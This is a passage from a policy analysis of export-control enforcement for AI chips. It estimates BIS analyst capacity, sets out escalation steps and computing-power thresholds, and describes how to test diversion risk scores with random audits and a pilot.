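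In *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement*, Banks (2026) calls the bureau's core technology "antiquated". His letter cites a Reuters report that BIS learned how Huawei was getting chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC only after a private firm took some apart and alerted TSMC. The letter is weaker evidence about BIS's current tools, because in it Banks asks the bureau what those tools are.

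Banks requested a staff briefing, so any answer may stay private. It is also unclear what BIS has bought since. Peters promised "advanced analytics" in February, but Kessler described no new enforcement software in budget testimony five months later.

### How much work a team could do

Because BIS doesn't record how long its tasks take, a capacity estimate has to use invented numbers. Suppose 30 analysts, about half the 57 that BIS wants to hire, work only on chip alerts, and each has 1,500 hours a year after leave, training and meetings.

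1. The team has 30 × 1,500 = 45,000 hours.
2. First reviews of 10,000 alerts take 3 hours each, or 30,000 hours.
3. The remaining 15,000 hours are enough for 375 full cases at 40 hours each.

If 3.75% of alerts need a full case, the team can just keep up. In the survey of 19 banks, about 9.5% of alerts became cases. At that rate, the team would need 46 analysts to do 68,000 hours of work.

A small rise in alerts does disproportionate damage, because first reviews use up the time for full cases.

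| Alerts a year | Hours for first reviews | Full cases possible | Full cases needed | Added to the backlog each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 24,000 | 525 | 300 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 375 | 375 | 0 |
| 12,000 | 36,000 | 225 | 450 | 225 |
| 15,000 | 45,000 | 0 | 563 | 563 |

If alerts rise 20%, from 10,000 to 12,000 a year, the team completes 40% fewer cases. After one year at that level, 225 cases are waiting, which is another full year's work at the same pace. The team has no spare time even at 10,000 alerts. If a network failure adds 1,000 alerts, reviewing them takes as long as completing 75 full cases, and the team catches up only if a quieter period follows.

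Ranking puts the weakest cases at the back of the queue but doesn't by itself shorten it. BIS could also use the ranking to decide which first reviews to skip. With 12,000 alerts, automatically closing the 3,000 lowest-ranked ones would save 9,000 hours, exactly enough for the 225 cases that staff would otherwise not have time to handle. This would work only if none of the 3,000 deserved a full case, which BIS would have to check with random audits.

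Besides analysts, site visits and special agents are bottlenecks. If a fifth of the 375 cases needed a visit, those 75 visits would equal about 5% of BIS's yearly end-use checks. If another 75 cases went to special agents, they would fully occupy 8 to 13 agents at the FBI's usual workload.

### Ways to add capacity

The next table shows how many alerts the same team could handle without a backlog if it had help, using invented figures for the effects of that help. The average alert now takes 3 + 0.0375 × 40 = 4.5 hours, assuming 3.75% of all alerts still need a full case.

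| Change | Alerts a year without a backlog |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| Ten more analysts | 13,300 |
| Software halves the time for a first review | 15,000 |
| Chipmakers resolve 60% of alerts before BIS sees them | 16,700 |
| Auditors save analysts 10 hours on each full case | 10,900 |
| Partner agencies take over 50 full cases | 10,400 |

CSIS predicted that fairly modest spending on software could make BIS analysts 5 to 10 times as productive. It recommended $25 million a year for five years. It also recommended 48 more enforcement posts, because better software would find more suspects than the existing agents could investigate. BIS would depend on its software supplier to keep the system running and explain its scores. The supplier might also sell compliance software to the resellers that BIS is ranking, which would give it a reason not to offend them.

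Having chipmakers review alerts first saves the most time in the example. At an hour per alert, 10,000 alerts would take nearly a fifth of the working time of Nvidia's three dozen compliance staff. Nvidia would be judging its own customers, but BIS's team could review a random 5% of the alerts that chipmakers closed and still handle about 16,100 alerts a year.

Chipmakers would also need to ask BIS what counts as a good explanation for an alert. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, says the Commerce Department is engaging less with industry while it emphasizes enforcement. Companies that can't get an answer may forward every alert, which would undo the savings in staff time.

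Accredited auditors would save few analyst hours, but they could visit sites that BIS's officers can't reach. The requested 290 agents and 23 support specialists would cost about $485,000 per post. For the cost of one post, BIS could buy about 24 inspections at a hypothetical $20,000 each, the price used earlier.

An auditor paid by the operator has a reason to be lenient, and a stronger one if it also sells the operator advice. BIS could instead choose the auditors and pay them from a fee on all large operators. The auditors would still lack an agent's legal powers, and limits on sharing export filings would restrict which records they could compare.

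BIS names Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates among its partners against diversion. Singapore Customs has powers in Singapore that BIS officers lack, such as searching a warehouse under local law. But each of these countries also wants data centers and trade, so its officials may be reluctant to pursue a large investor. They would also decide how quickly to act, and could stop helping during a trade dispute. BIS would do best to ask partners to do specific tasks, such as confirming whether a shipment left the port, and to keep enough officers in the region to follow up when partners don't respond.

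In the United States, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations could take some of the criminal cases. Their agents have fewer cases each, but chip cases would have to compete with their agencies' other priorities.

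## Steps of escalation and thresholds based on computing power

A BIS team with time for a few hundred full cases a year has to settle most alerts with checks that cost less than an overseas inspection. It could list the possible actions roughly in order of cost and move to the next only if the previous one didn't explain the alert. No agency seems to use such a sequence for AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a rough outline in which location checks run continuously, occasional video checks corroborate them, and inspectors visit only sites that are high-risk or where something looks wrong.

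The table expands that outline into eight steps. The deadline for returning chips is Avellar and Grunewald's, and the other time limits are invented.

| Step | Evidence needed to start | Who decides | Time limit | What closes the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic recheck | Any failed check | Software | 2 to 14 days, depending on the operator's tier | A valid reply from the right place |
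| 2. Written query | The chip is still silent | Chipmaker or BIS analyst | 7 days | An explanation that a later check confirms |
| 3. Document request | No answer, or one that conflicts with other records | BIS analyst | 14 days | Records that trace the chip to an allowed site or to a scrapyard |
| 4. Live video check | The papers look right but the chip stays silent | BIS analyst | 3 days | Staff switch on chips the analyst picks, and the chips sign a challenge |
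| 5. Return of sampled chips | The operator refuses the video check, or it settles nothing | BIS supervisor | 24 to 48 hours | Every sampled chip arrives and passes an identity test |
| 6. Site inspection | A sampled chip doesn't arrive, or the expected benefit is high | BIS supervisor, with the host government | 30 days | Inspectors find the chips and test them |
| 7. Hold on further shipments | A refusal, a contradicted location or a high probability of diversion | Senior BIS official, or the supplier | 30 days, renewable | The buyer accounts for the missing chips |
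| 8. Civil or criminal investigation | Specific evidence of a violation | Special agents, then BIS lawyers or prosecutors | Review every 90 days | A penalty, charges, or a written decision to stop |

Some alerts should skip steps. If a chip that should be in Johor replies from Hong Kong, an analyst should see the alert the same day and might send it straight to special agents, because a written query could warn the buyer.

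BIS already has the power to take some of these steps, while others are only proposals.

| Step | Legal position in December 2026 | How someone could deceive BIS |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic recheck | Nvidia requires it of some cloud providers, but no law does | Take over a landmark server |
| 2. Written query | BIS can already ask | Claim that the server is under repair |
| 3. Document request | BIS can already demand records | Forge leases and invoices |
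| 4. Live video check | Proposal | Send AI-generated video or show dummy servers |
| 5. Return of sampled chips | Proposal | Send replicas, or move serial numbers to other chips |
| 6. Site inspection | BIS already does this, if the host government allows it | Stage a false data center for the visit |
| 7. Hold on further shipments | BIS can refuse a license, and can require one in some other cases | Order through a new company |
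| 8. Investigation | BIS and the Justice Department already do this | Destroy records or leave the country |

BIS could probably introduce the two proposed checks through license conditions. Its January 2026 rule on certain chip exports to China already sets conditions, such as requiring the recipient to screen its customers. A license for exports to Malaysia could require the buyer to accept video checks and return requests. These conditions would not cover chips that arrived in Malaysia before such exports required a license.

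### Video checks, returned chips and inspections

Avellar and Grunewald describe two kinds of video check. The first uses fixed cameras, as nuclear inspectors do. Each camera has a cryptographic certificate that proves its identity. Each is also in view of another camera, which records anyone who tampers with it. The second kind is a walkthrough, in which a worker carries a camera through the building while an auditor gives instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. The walkthrough suits a single alert better because nobody has to install anything first.

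The unpredictable instructions make it harder to substitute a recording or a live deepfake. They don't prove that a server works, so the auditor should also ask the worker to connect a silent server and check whether its chip signs a challenge. If the chip is already replying, the auditor could have the worker unplug the server and check that the replies stop.

In a return request, BIS would list chips by serial number and give the operator a day or two to ship them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Avellar and Grunewald propose starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, because each office would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a replica. BIS could lend the operator replacement chips in the meantime.

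The chance of catching a diversion this way depends on the sample:

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

*P* is the chance that the sample includes at least one diverted chip, *f* is the share of chips diverted, and *n* is the number of chips BIS requests. If a tenth of alert B's 2,048 chips were diverted, a random sample of 5 would include at least one of them 41% of the time, and a sample of 20 would do so 88% of the time. Even if BIS received all 20 chips it requested, it could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of the chips, or 285, were diverted.

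The formula assumes that a smuggler can't return a diverted chip before the deadline. Flights from southern China to Malaysia take only a few hours, so 48 hours might be enough to retrieve a handful of chips. A 24-hour deadline would be safer, though honest operators would miss it more often.

Before an inspection, the operator would send BIS an inventory, a map of the racks, and the names and credentials of everyone who will meet the inspectors. Checking credentials matters because one defendant in the Super Micro case allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Inspectors would then compare a random sample of serial numbers with the records, look for tampered labels and test whether the machines run. A visit can be useful even without good records, because an inspector may notice that a building is too small for the servers the buyer ordered.

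All three checks work only at places BIS knows about. Avellar and Grunewald point out that international nuclear inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program partly because they relied so heavily at first on inspecting facilities. Similarly, an operator could pass an inspection in Johor while a sister company diverted chips through Jakarta.

### Holds and investigations

A hold limits the damage while officials look for the chips, but it doesn't recover any. BIS can now delay or refuse the next license for most buyers in Malaysia and the other four countries in the November rule. According to National Law Review, it can also require a license for sales that don't otherwise need one, by telling a supplier that certain items present an unacceptable risk of diversion to the kind of data center the rule restricts. That power would fit alert B if its chips might now be serving Chinese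 companies from a large data center. It might not fit D, whose 64 chips would be far too few to reach the rule's threshold by themselves. A supplier can also decide on its own to stop selling, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says it may also act against countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, for example by restricting imports from them. That would be far too drastic a response to a single alert.

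If officials find specific evidence of a violation, they can choose a civil or a criminal case. BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign reseller without another agency, and a civil case usually needs less proof. To arrest the reseller's owner, the Justice Department would need an indictment and probably another country's agreement to extradite. Special agents should make this choice before anyone questions the owner, because of the immunity rules described earlier.

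### What 12 million TPP measures

Analysts need a measure of size to decide how far to take each alert. A count of chips treats old and new models alike, so US export rules use total processing performance. For one chip,

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times M \times b$$

where *M* is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, and *b* is the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion of these operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. The aggregate TPP of a cluster is the sum over its chips.

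The November 2026 rule draws a line at 12 million aggregate TPP, or about 750 H100s. These conversions are from National Law Review.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

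TPP leaves out some differences between chips. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 has more and faster memory, which makes it better at some AI tasks.

The rule's threshold applies only to the computing power that a data center provides to companies from China and other restricted countries, and is unrelated to sorting alerts. A data center in Johor with 20,000 H100s and no such customers would fall below the threshold.

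BIS could still use the number for triage, and it would have much of the data. Monthly reports on exempt sales include TPP. License applications also had to state the total for each item, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations from August 2026.

But a minimum of 12 million TPP for reviewing alerts would be too high. The first installment of the Gatekeeper network's Lenovo order was 256 chips, or about 4.1 million TPP, and the shipments that C4ADS traced averaged about a dozen chips, or 0.2 million. BIS has used a lower threshold for a different purpose. JD Supra reports that under one exception in the unenforced Diffusion Rule, exporters would have had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more (about 200 H100s). The Lenovo installment would have required notice if the exception had applied to it.

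### Three ways to set a threshold

A fixed size threshold is easy to explain, but it ignores the evidence of diversion. Ranking by expected diverted computing power accounts for both size and evidence by multiplying an alert's aggregate TPP by its probability of diversion. A mixed rule uses the same ranking but guarantees a review of any alert that is either very likely to involve diversion or very large.

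The table applies all three rules to alerts A to D, assuming every chip is an H100, and to a new alert, E. In E, eight chips reply from the wrong country and the estimated probability of diversion is 90%. The second rule requires a review of alerts with at least 200,000 expected diverted TPP. The mixed rule also requires a review of any alert with a probability of at least 50% or a size above 12 million TPP. The 200,000 and 50% cutoffs are invented.

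| Alert | Aggregate TPP | Probability | Expected diverted TPP | Size above 12 million | Expected TPP | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.13 million | 0.0002 | 25 | No | No | No |
| B | 32.4 million | 0.24 | 7.9 million | Review | Review | Review |
| C | 317 million | 0.0001 | 32,000 | Review | No | Review |
| D | 1.0 million | 0.29 | 290,000 | No | Review | Review |
| E | 0.13 million | 0.90 | 114,000 | No | No | Review |

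The fixed threshold picks C, which is almost certainly innocent, and misses D and E. Expected TPP picks D but drops E, even though E is the most likely diversion of the five and might reveal a route that larger shipments also use. It also drops C, and that would be a disaster if C's low probability were wrong.

So 12 million TPP might suit triage as the threshold for guaranteed human review, provided that the review starts with a step that takes little effort. A network failure could easily stop 758 chips at a large data center from reporting. The automatic recheck would clear most such alerts, and the rest would get a written query. Size alone would not trigger an inspection.

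### Splitting and grouping

Suppose a smuggler sends 500 H100s to each of four sites. Each site holds 7.9 million TPP, below the 12 million threshold, but the total is about 31.7 million. If each alert has a 2% probability of diversion, its expected diverted TPP is about 158,000, so no site meets the other two rules' thresholds either. The combined expected diverted TPP is 633,000, which is enough for a review. This total is the same however the smuggler divides the chips, so splitting them avoids a review only if analysts judge each site separately.

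Earlier export rules had a similar problem with chips themselves. In 2023, BIS added a performance density test, partly to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a banned one, as Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) explains.

The November rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight describe as sites whose networks let them operate as a single pool. This makes sense for remote access, because a customer needs connected chips to train a large model, but it would be a poor test for diversion, because boxed servers in separate warehouses have no network. Morrison Foerster identify the method of adding up sites as a key issue for public comment, so it may change.

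For triage, analysts could use four other links.

| Link | What it could reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | One person controls all four buyers | The shared director is a professional nominee |
| Reseller | One seller supplies several buyers whose chips go silent | It is the only authorized seller in the country |
| Address | Several buyers use the same empty office | They rent racks in the same data center |
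| Time | Chips at several sites go silent in the same week | A faulty software update reached all of them |

Proven common ownership should be enough by itself to group alerts. One of BIS's abolished data-center programs set a precedent by basing a limit on the combined TPP of a company and all its parents and subsidiaries, according to CustomsMobile.

The other links are weaker, so it would be safer to require two of them. Address and time shouldn't count as two, because a power cut would explain both. Without these limits, a reseller with 40 honest customers who each own 20 H100s would look like a single buyer with 12.7 million TPP.

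Grouping should also cover a long enough period to catch repeated small orders. The two companies in the latest Singapore charges allegedly acquired 917 servers in 41 transactions over about nine months, averaging roughly 22 servers each. If each server had held eight H100s, which prosecutors haven't claimed, an average purchase would have been about 2.8 million TPP. A running total would have passed the 12 million threshold at about the fifth purchase, even if no single purchase exceeded it.

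Grouping companies wrongly does less harm if each company still has its own probability. BIS could then use the group's total size to decide whether a person should review the alerts, but it would hold a company's shipments only if it had evidence about that company or proof that a suspect controlled it.

### One inspection for four alerts

Alert A would stay at the automatic recheck, and C would get a written query because of its size. The cost comparison in the earlier section justifies inspecting both B and D, but if BIS has only one inspection available, it should compare their expected benefits per staff hour. The benefits below come from that section, and the hours are invented.

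| Alert | Expected benefit of an inspection | Staff hours | Benefit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $24 | 40 | Under $1 |
| B | $7.5 million | 120 | $62,000 |
| C | $30,000 | 200 | $150 |
| D | $275,000 | 40 | $6,900 |

B should get the inspection, and BIS should hold its next shipment in the meantime. D would come first only if inspecting B took about 27 times as long as inspecting D. Subtracting the cost of each visit and the expected harm to an innocent operator would not change the order.

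D could still get a video check. If that took 6 hours and had a 25% chance of success, its expected benefit would be about $137,000, or $23,000 per hour. That is more than three times the hourly benefit of inspecting D, even though the video check is half as likely to succeed.

### Urgent alerts, old alerts and warnings to smugglers

The best order can change if a second inspection becomes available two weeks later. Suppose D's buyer is due to receive another shipment in five days, and an inspection would have a 50% chance of helping before delivery but only 10% after. Waiting would reduce the expected benefit by about $220,000. If B's chips have sent no signal for months and another two weeks would make no difference, the inspectors should visit D first and B second.

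A small change in the estimates could reverse this conclusion because so much is at stake in B. If waiting lowered the chance of success in B even slightly, from 50% to 48%, the delay would cost nearly $300,000, and B should go first. A hold on D's shipment would avoid the choice, because inspectors could deal with B first without missing D's deadline.

Low-ranked alerts may never be reviewed if new alerts keep arriving ahead of them. Each should have a deadline for either closing it or taking the next step. Its score should also rise if the chip stays silent, because most honest operators eventually repair their networks. Suppose that after 90 days, 90% of diverted chips but only 5% of the others are still silent. The likelihood ratio would be 18, which would raise the probability of diversion for a typical alert from 0.2% to about 3.5%.

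Because a written query can warn a smuggler, BIS should first check sources the buyer doesn't see, such as export filings, bank reports and the records of US sellers. If these greatly increase suspicion, agents should decide whether to contact the buyer at all. BIS could also send routine queries to randomly chosen buyers, so that receiving one would reveal little.

Even a hold can warn the buyer, because the servers don't arrive. Special agents might want to let a shipment go ahead and follow it, while licensing staff want to stop it. Following a shipment of 64 chips could be worthwhile if it revealed the route and the final user, but the same evidence would probably not justify losing another 2,048 chips. One senior official should make that decision before the supplier's next delivery date.

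## Testing a risk score when confirmed diversions are rare

Inspecting alert B (24% estimated probability of diversion) and leaving alert A (0.02%) to an automatic recheck makes sense only if those estimates are roughly right. BIS could check such estimates by comparing many scores with what happened to the chips, but it would confirm few diversions and never learn the truth about most of the alerts it closed.

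### Why an accuracy figure misleads

If 1 in 500 alerts involves a diversion, 10,000 alerts include 20 diversions. Software that closed every alert would be correct on the other 9,980, so it would be 99.8% accurate and catch nothing. Suppose a score instead picks 500 alerts for review, including 12 of the 20 diversions. It wrongly flags 488 alerts and misses 8 diversions, so it is only 95% accurate, although it is far more useful.

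Even this calculation requires knowing the true outcome of all 10,000 alerts. In practice, BIS would know the outcome only for alerts that someone had investigated, a problem that statisticians call selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem. If only some patients get the definitive test for a disease, a study of those patients can misjudge how well a cheaper test works for everyone.

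Investigators may also have information that the score doesn't use, such as an informant's tip. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), the data may then give only a range for the score's performance. For an exact estimate, the choice of which alerts to investigate must be unrelated to whether the chips were diverted, among alerts with the same recorded facts, and every kind of alert must have some chance of being chosen. Random audits meet both conditions by design, as long as the auditors establish what happened.

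The choice of which cases to investigate can distort the model as well as its test results. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* simulated 50 runs of 1,000 insurance investigations each. When the most suspicious claim was always picked, the investigated claims all had the highest values of two traits, so the model could estimate the traits' combined effect but not the effect of each one.

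Verdicts also come late, as the ALX case showed. Suppose reviewers open 40 alerts and confirm 4 diversions within six months and a total of 12 within three years. Precision would rise from 10% to 30% without any change in the score, so a fair comparison of two scores needs alerts of the same age.

### What to measure

Precision matters most among the alerts that staff have time to review. If 12 of 40 reviewed alerts prove to be diversions, precision is 30%, but 40 alerts are a small sample. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, shows how far off the figure could be:

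$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p* is the measured precision (0.30), *n* is the number of alerts (40), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 18% to 45%. The formula treats the alerts as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger if one buyer was behind several of the 12 diversions.

Recall is harder to measure because it depends on the diversions that nobody found. Suppose 10,000 other alerts got low scores, and officials fully check a random 300 of them and find no diversion. The highest rate *r* that is still reasonably compatible with this result solves

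$$(1 - r)^{300} = 0.05$$

which gives about 1%. So there could still be 100 diversions among the 10,000. If the reviewers found 12, recall could be anywhere from 100% down to 12 in 112, or 11%. To push the limit down to 0.1%, officials would have to check about 3,000 alerts and find nothing.

A score is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often diversion occurs. Of 50 alerts that each got a probability near 20%, about 10 should prove to be diversions. Small groups are a weak test, because even if the score were perfectly calibrated, a group of 10 such alerts would include no diversions about one time in nine. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, note that logistic regression tends to give calibrated probabilities, while naive Bayes does not. Naive Bayes is the likelihood-ratio method with every sign treated as independent. Its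 probabilities can be corrected, but only with confirmed cases.

The last measure is the diverted computing power found per staff hour, which should include hours spent on false positives. Suppose the 40 reviews took 1,600 hours, 11 of the diversions involved 8 H100s each, and the twelfth involved 2,048. The team would have found about 21,000 TPP per hour, or about 870 without the largest case. BIS should report both figures, because finding one large case by luck can make a mediocre risk score look excellent.

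### Random audits of low-scoring alerts

Auditors don't have to give every low-scoring alert the same chance of selection. They can check the more suspicious ones more often, then correct for this by dividing each result by its chance of selection:

$$\text{estimated missed diversions} = \sum_{i} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

The sum covers the audited alerts. For each one, *y* is 1 if it was a diversion and 0 if not, and *π* is the chance that auditors would pick it.

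| Group | Alerts | Audited | Chance of selection | Each diversion found counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling scores | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 5 |
| Lowest scores | 9,000 | 100 | 1.1% | 90 |

If the auditors find two diversions in the first group and none in the second, the estimate is 10 missed diversions. Finding one in the second group as well would raise it to 100. The method is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off. The estimate also leaves out any alert that had no chance of being selected.

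Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested this idea with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. They treated random tax audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population of taxpayers and compared several methods of choosing 600 audits a year, with results delayed by a year.

| Method | Underreported tax found | Average error in estimated misreporting | Typical spread between runs |
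|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Weighted random selection | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Purely random selection | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

The first two methods found similar amounts of tax, and the difference could be due to chance. Choosing only the highest scores gave consistent but biased estimates for taxpayers as a whole. Weighted selection removed nearly all of that bias, but its estimates varied widely from run to run. Estimates from chip audits would probably vary more, because diversions may be very rare, whereas nearly half of the purely random tax audits found at least $200 of misreporting. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) proposes adjusting the chances of selection as results come in, which gives more precise estimates for the same number of checks.

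Even a full audit can miss violations. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that the IRS adjusts its random-audit results for misreporting that examiners failed to detect, which raises its estimate for individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion. GAO found that the IRS had not analyzed why its examiners missed so much. In a chip audit, a room of dummy servers could similarly fool an inspector, so auditors should have each sampled chip sign a cryptographic challenge.

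### Learning from confirmed and unlabeled cases

BIS will have a short list of confirmed diversions and a very long list of alerts whose truth it doesn't know. Treating the unknown alerts as innocent would teach a model that undetected diversions are harmless. Elkan and Noto showed how to correct for this if the confirmed cases are a random sample of all diversions. Under that condition,

$$P(\text{diversion}) = \frac{P(\text{confirmed diversion})}{c}$$

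where *c* is the share of diversions that anyone confirms. Suppose a model gives an alert a 5% chance of becoming a confirmed case. If authorities confirm a quarter of diversions, the chance of diversion is 20%. If they confirm a tenth, it is 50%. The order of the alerts stays the same whatever *c* is, so BIS could rank alerts without knowing it.

Elkan and Noto's main test was to find proteins that belonged in a specialist database. The model was given 2,453 of them as examples and had to find 348 more among 4,906 unlabeled proteins. With 100 false positives allowed, their better method missed 7.6% of all the proteins that belonged, compared with 9.6% for the best earlier method. But the examples made up about 88% of the proteins that belonged, whereas Epoch AI's median guess is that about 25% of chip smuggling is discovered.

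Confirmed chip diversions aren't a random sample of all diversions, so a model that predicts confirmed cases can get even the order of companies wrong. In the earlier example, authorities caught half of the new companies that diverted chips but only a tenth of the established ones. At those rates, a new company with a 2% chance of diversion has a 1% chance of becoming a confirmed case. An established company with a 5% chance of diversion has only a 0.5% chance of becoming one, so the model would rank the new company as riskier even though the established company is more likely to divert chips.

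Estimating *c* is also difficult. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) explains that a lack of confirmed cases can mean either that diversion is rare or that detection is poor, and that the data alone aren't enough to distinguish the two. Elkan and Noto estimate *c* from the model's average output for confirmed cases. This works only if the recorded facts make diversion almost certain in those cases. If *c* is really 25% but the facts support only a 40% average probability of diversion in the confirmed cases, the estimate will be 10%, and every resulting probability will be 2.5 times too high.

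Newer methods allow for bias in the sample of confirmed cases. According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, the existing ones need either an estimate of each case's chance of detection or restrictive assumptions. For now, this kind of learning could suggest which closed alerts to recheck, but BIS shouldn't use its probabilities to justify holding a shipment.

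### Planted cases, second reviews and replays

A planted case is a fictitious alert that supervisors add to the queue, with matching records. They might copy the Gatekeeper network's Lenovo purchase under invented names. If analysts pursue 40 of 50 planted alerts, the detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. That rate measures how well staff and software handle a method BIS already knows, so a smuggler with a new method could still get through every time. Supervisors must also remove each planted case before anyone contacts a real company.

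BIS could test the whole process by having a cooperative operator move a few servers to another authorized site without telling the analysts. The test would show whether the move raises an alert and how many days pass before a person reads it.

In a blind second review, another analyst judges the same alert without seeing the score or the first decision. When most alerts are innocent, the two analysts can often agree by chance. If each closed a random 90% of alerts, they would agree 82% of the time, so 90% agreement is only a moderate result. They can also agree and both be wrong, for example because both trusted the same forged lease.

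A replay tests whether the score would have flagged an old case in time. The hard part is using only what BIS could have known on the date being replayed. A replay of Megaspeed as of June 2024 could include the company's recent formation, but not the 2025 press investigation or the 2026 Entity List addition. BIS would need dated copies of its records, because a database that keeps only the latest version would bring later discoveries into the test.

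The replay should also score a few hundred ordinary buyers from the same month. If Megaspeed came third among 200, the score would have been useful, but if it came eightieth, reviewers would probably never have reached it. No location checks existed then, so a replay can test only how the score rates buyers and shipments. It is also limited to diversions that somebody eventually caught.

### What counts as a confirmed diversion

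All of these tests depend on what BIS records as a success.

| Event | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List addition | Agencies had reasonable cause to see involvement or a significant risk | Whether any chip moved |
| Indictment | A grand jury found enough evidence to bring charges | Whether the accused did it |
| Settlement | The company agreed to terms, perhaps without admitting anything | Whether the violation was diversion or bad paperwork |
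| Conviction or guilty plea | The accused committed the offense charged | Where the chips are, if the offense was fraud |
| Verified diversion | Officials traced a chip to a place, user or use that its authorization doesn't allow | Who diverted it, and whether they knew |

Counting criminal charges and Entity List additions as verified diversions can inflate a score's precision. Suppose 12 of 40 reviewed alerts were labeled as diversions, but officials had verified only 5. In another 4, prosecutors had charged the buyer, and in the last 3, BIS had added the buyer to the Entity List. Precision would be 12.5% counting only verified diversions, 22.5% after adding the charges, and 30% after adding the Entity List cases. BIS should record each event separately, with its date and the serial numbers it covers, and use verified diversions as the main measure. It also needs separate labels for "chips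 verified in place" and "could not find out".

If officials blacklist a buyer partly because its alerts ranked high, counting the blacklisting as a correct prediction would be circular.

The date matters because the rules change. A data center might have lawfully begun renting thousands of its installed chips to a Chinese company in October 2026 but needed authorization to do so in December, under the new rule that National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes. Each outcome record should therefore include the rule that applied at the time, or a model will learn from contradictory examples.

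### When a score goes out of date

A score can get worse because smugglers adapt or because the law changes what a record means. For example, analysts used to learn little about a buyer in Malaysia from a missing license file. Since the November rule, a missing file for a new shipment could mean either that the buyer qualifies for the exception for US-headquartered companies or that somebody broke the rule.

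BIS can check the records for changes every week. If the share of new companies among high-scoring alerts fell from 40% to 15% in six months, smugglers might have started buying older companies, or fewer new cloud companies might be opening. BIS can tell which explanation is right only after it learns which alerts turned out to involve diversion, and that information comes late.

The results also vary by chance. If true precision is 30%, a batch of 40 reviewed alerts will contain 9 or fewer diversions about one time in five, so a drop from 12 to 9 is no reason to act. A drop to 4 would happen by chance less than once in 300 batches.

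Retraining the score makes sense when BIS understands what changed and has new outcomes to train on, including some from random audits. If a law has changed what one kind of record means, correcting that record's weight by hand would be quicker. BIS should withdraw the score if low-scoring alerts turn out to be diversions about as often as high-scoring ones, or if a major data source turns out to be wrong. Analysts would then return to a simple rule, such as reviewing the largest alerts first, until a replacement score passed its tests.

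A 2025 audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection*, found that the IRS had tested its models before using them, with random samples, control groups and old audit results. But the IRS had no adequate process for showing that the models then did better than the methods they replaced. The report also cites GAO's advice that agencies write down in advance how much drift they will accept.

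### A pilot for chip alerts

The design below uses the same invented figures as before, 10,000 alerts a year and a base rate of 1 in 500. The pilot excludes alerts with contradicted locations, because a person should review those immediately whatever their score.

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Comparison | The risk score against a ranking by total computing power alone |
| Sample | Each method picks its top three alerts every week for a year, or 156 in all |
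| Random audits | 300 alerts that neither method picked |
| Blinding | Reviewers don't see the score or which method picked the alert |
| Main outcome | Verified diversions within 12 months of the alert |
| Other outcomes | Diverted computing power found per staff hour, calibration, time lost by innocent operators, and share of alerts unresolved |

Reviewers would open an alert once if both methods picked it, and count the result for both. Related alerts would count as one case.

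With 156 alerts per method, the pilot would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% precision for the score and 2% for the size ranking, or about 16 diversions against 3. That target is optimistic because the year's alerts would include only 20 diversions. If the score found 10 and the size ranking found 3, the gap could be due to chance, and BIS would need a second year. Detecting a difference between 5% and 2% would take almost 600 alerts per method.

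The pilot could require 612 full checks if the two methods never picked the same alert. At 40 hours each, those checks would take about 24,500 hours, while the 30-person team in the staffing example had 15,000 hours for full cases. BIS would need six or seven more analysts for the year, or would have to accept fewer audits and a less precise estimate of recall.

BIS should fix its outcome measures and publish the main one internally before the first alert arrives, because the measures can conflict. When the IRS piloted a model for choosing individual tax returns to audit, the model yielded more tax per hour but also more audits that changed nothing, according to TIGTA. The IRS had not decided whether to use it. BIS should also calculate precision twice, counting unresolved alerts as innocent the first time and as diversions the second.

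The stopping rule could have three parts:

- BIS pauses the pilot if the first 100 random audits find three or more diversions. At a true rate of 1 in 500, that would happen only about once in 900 pilots, so the two rankings would probably be missing far more than expected.
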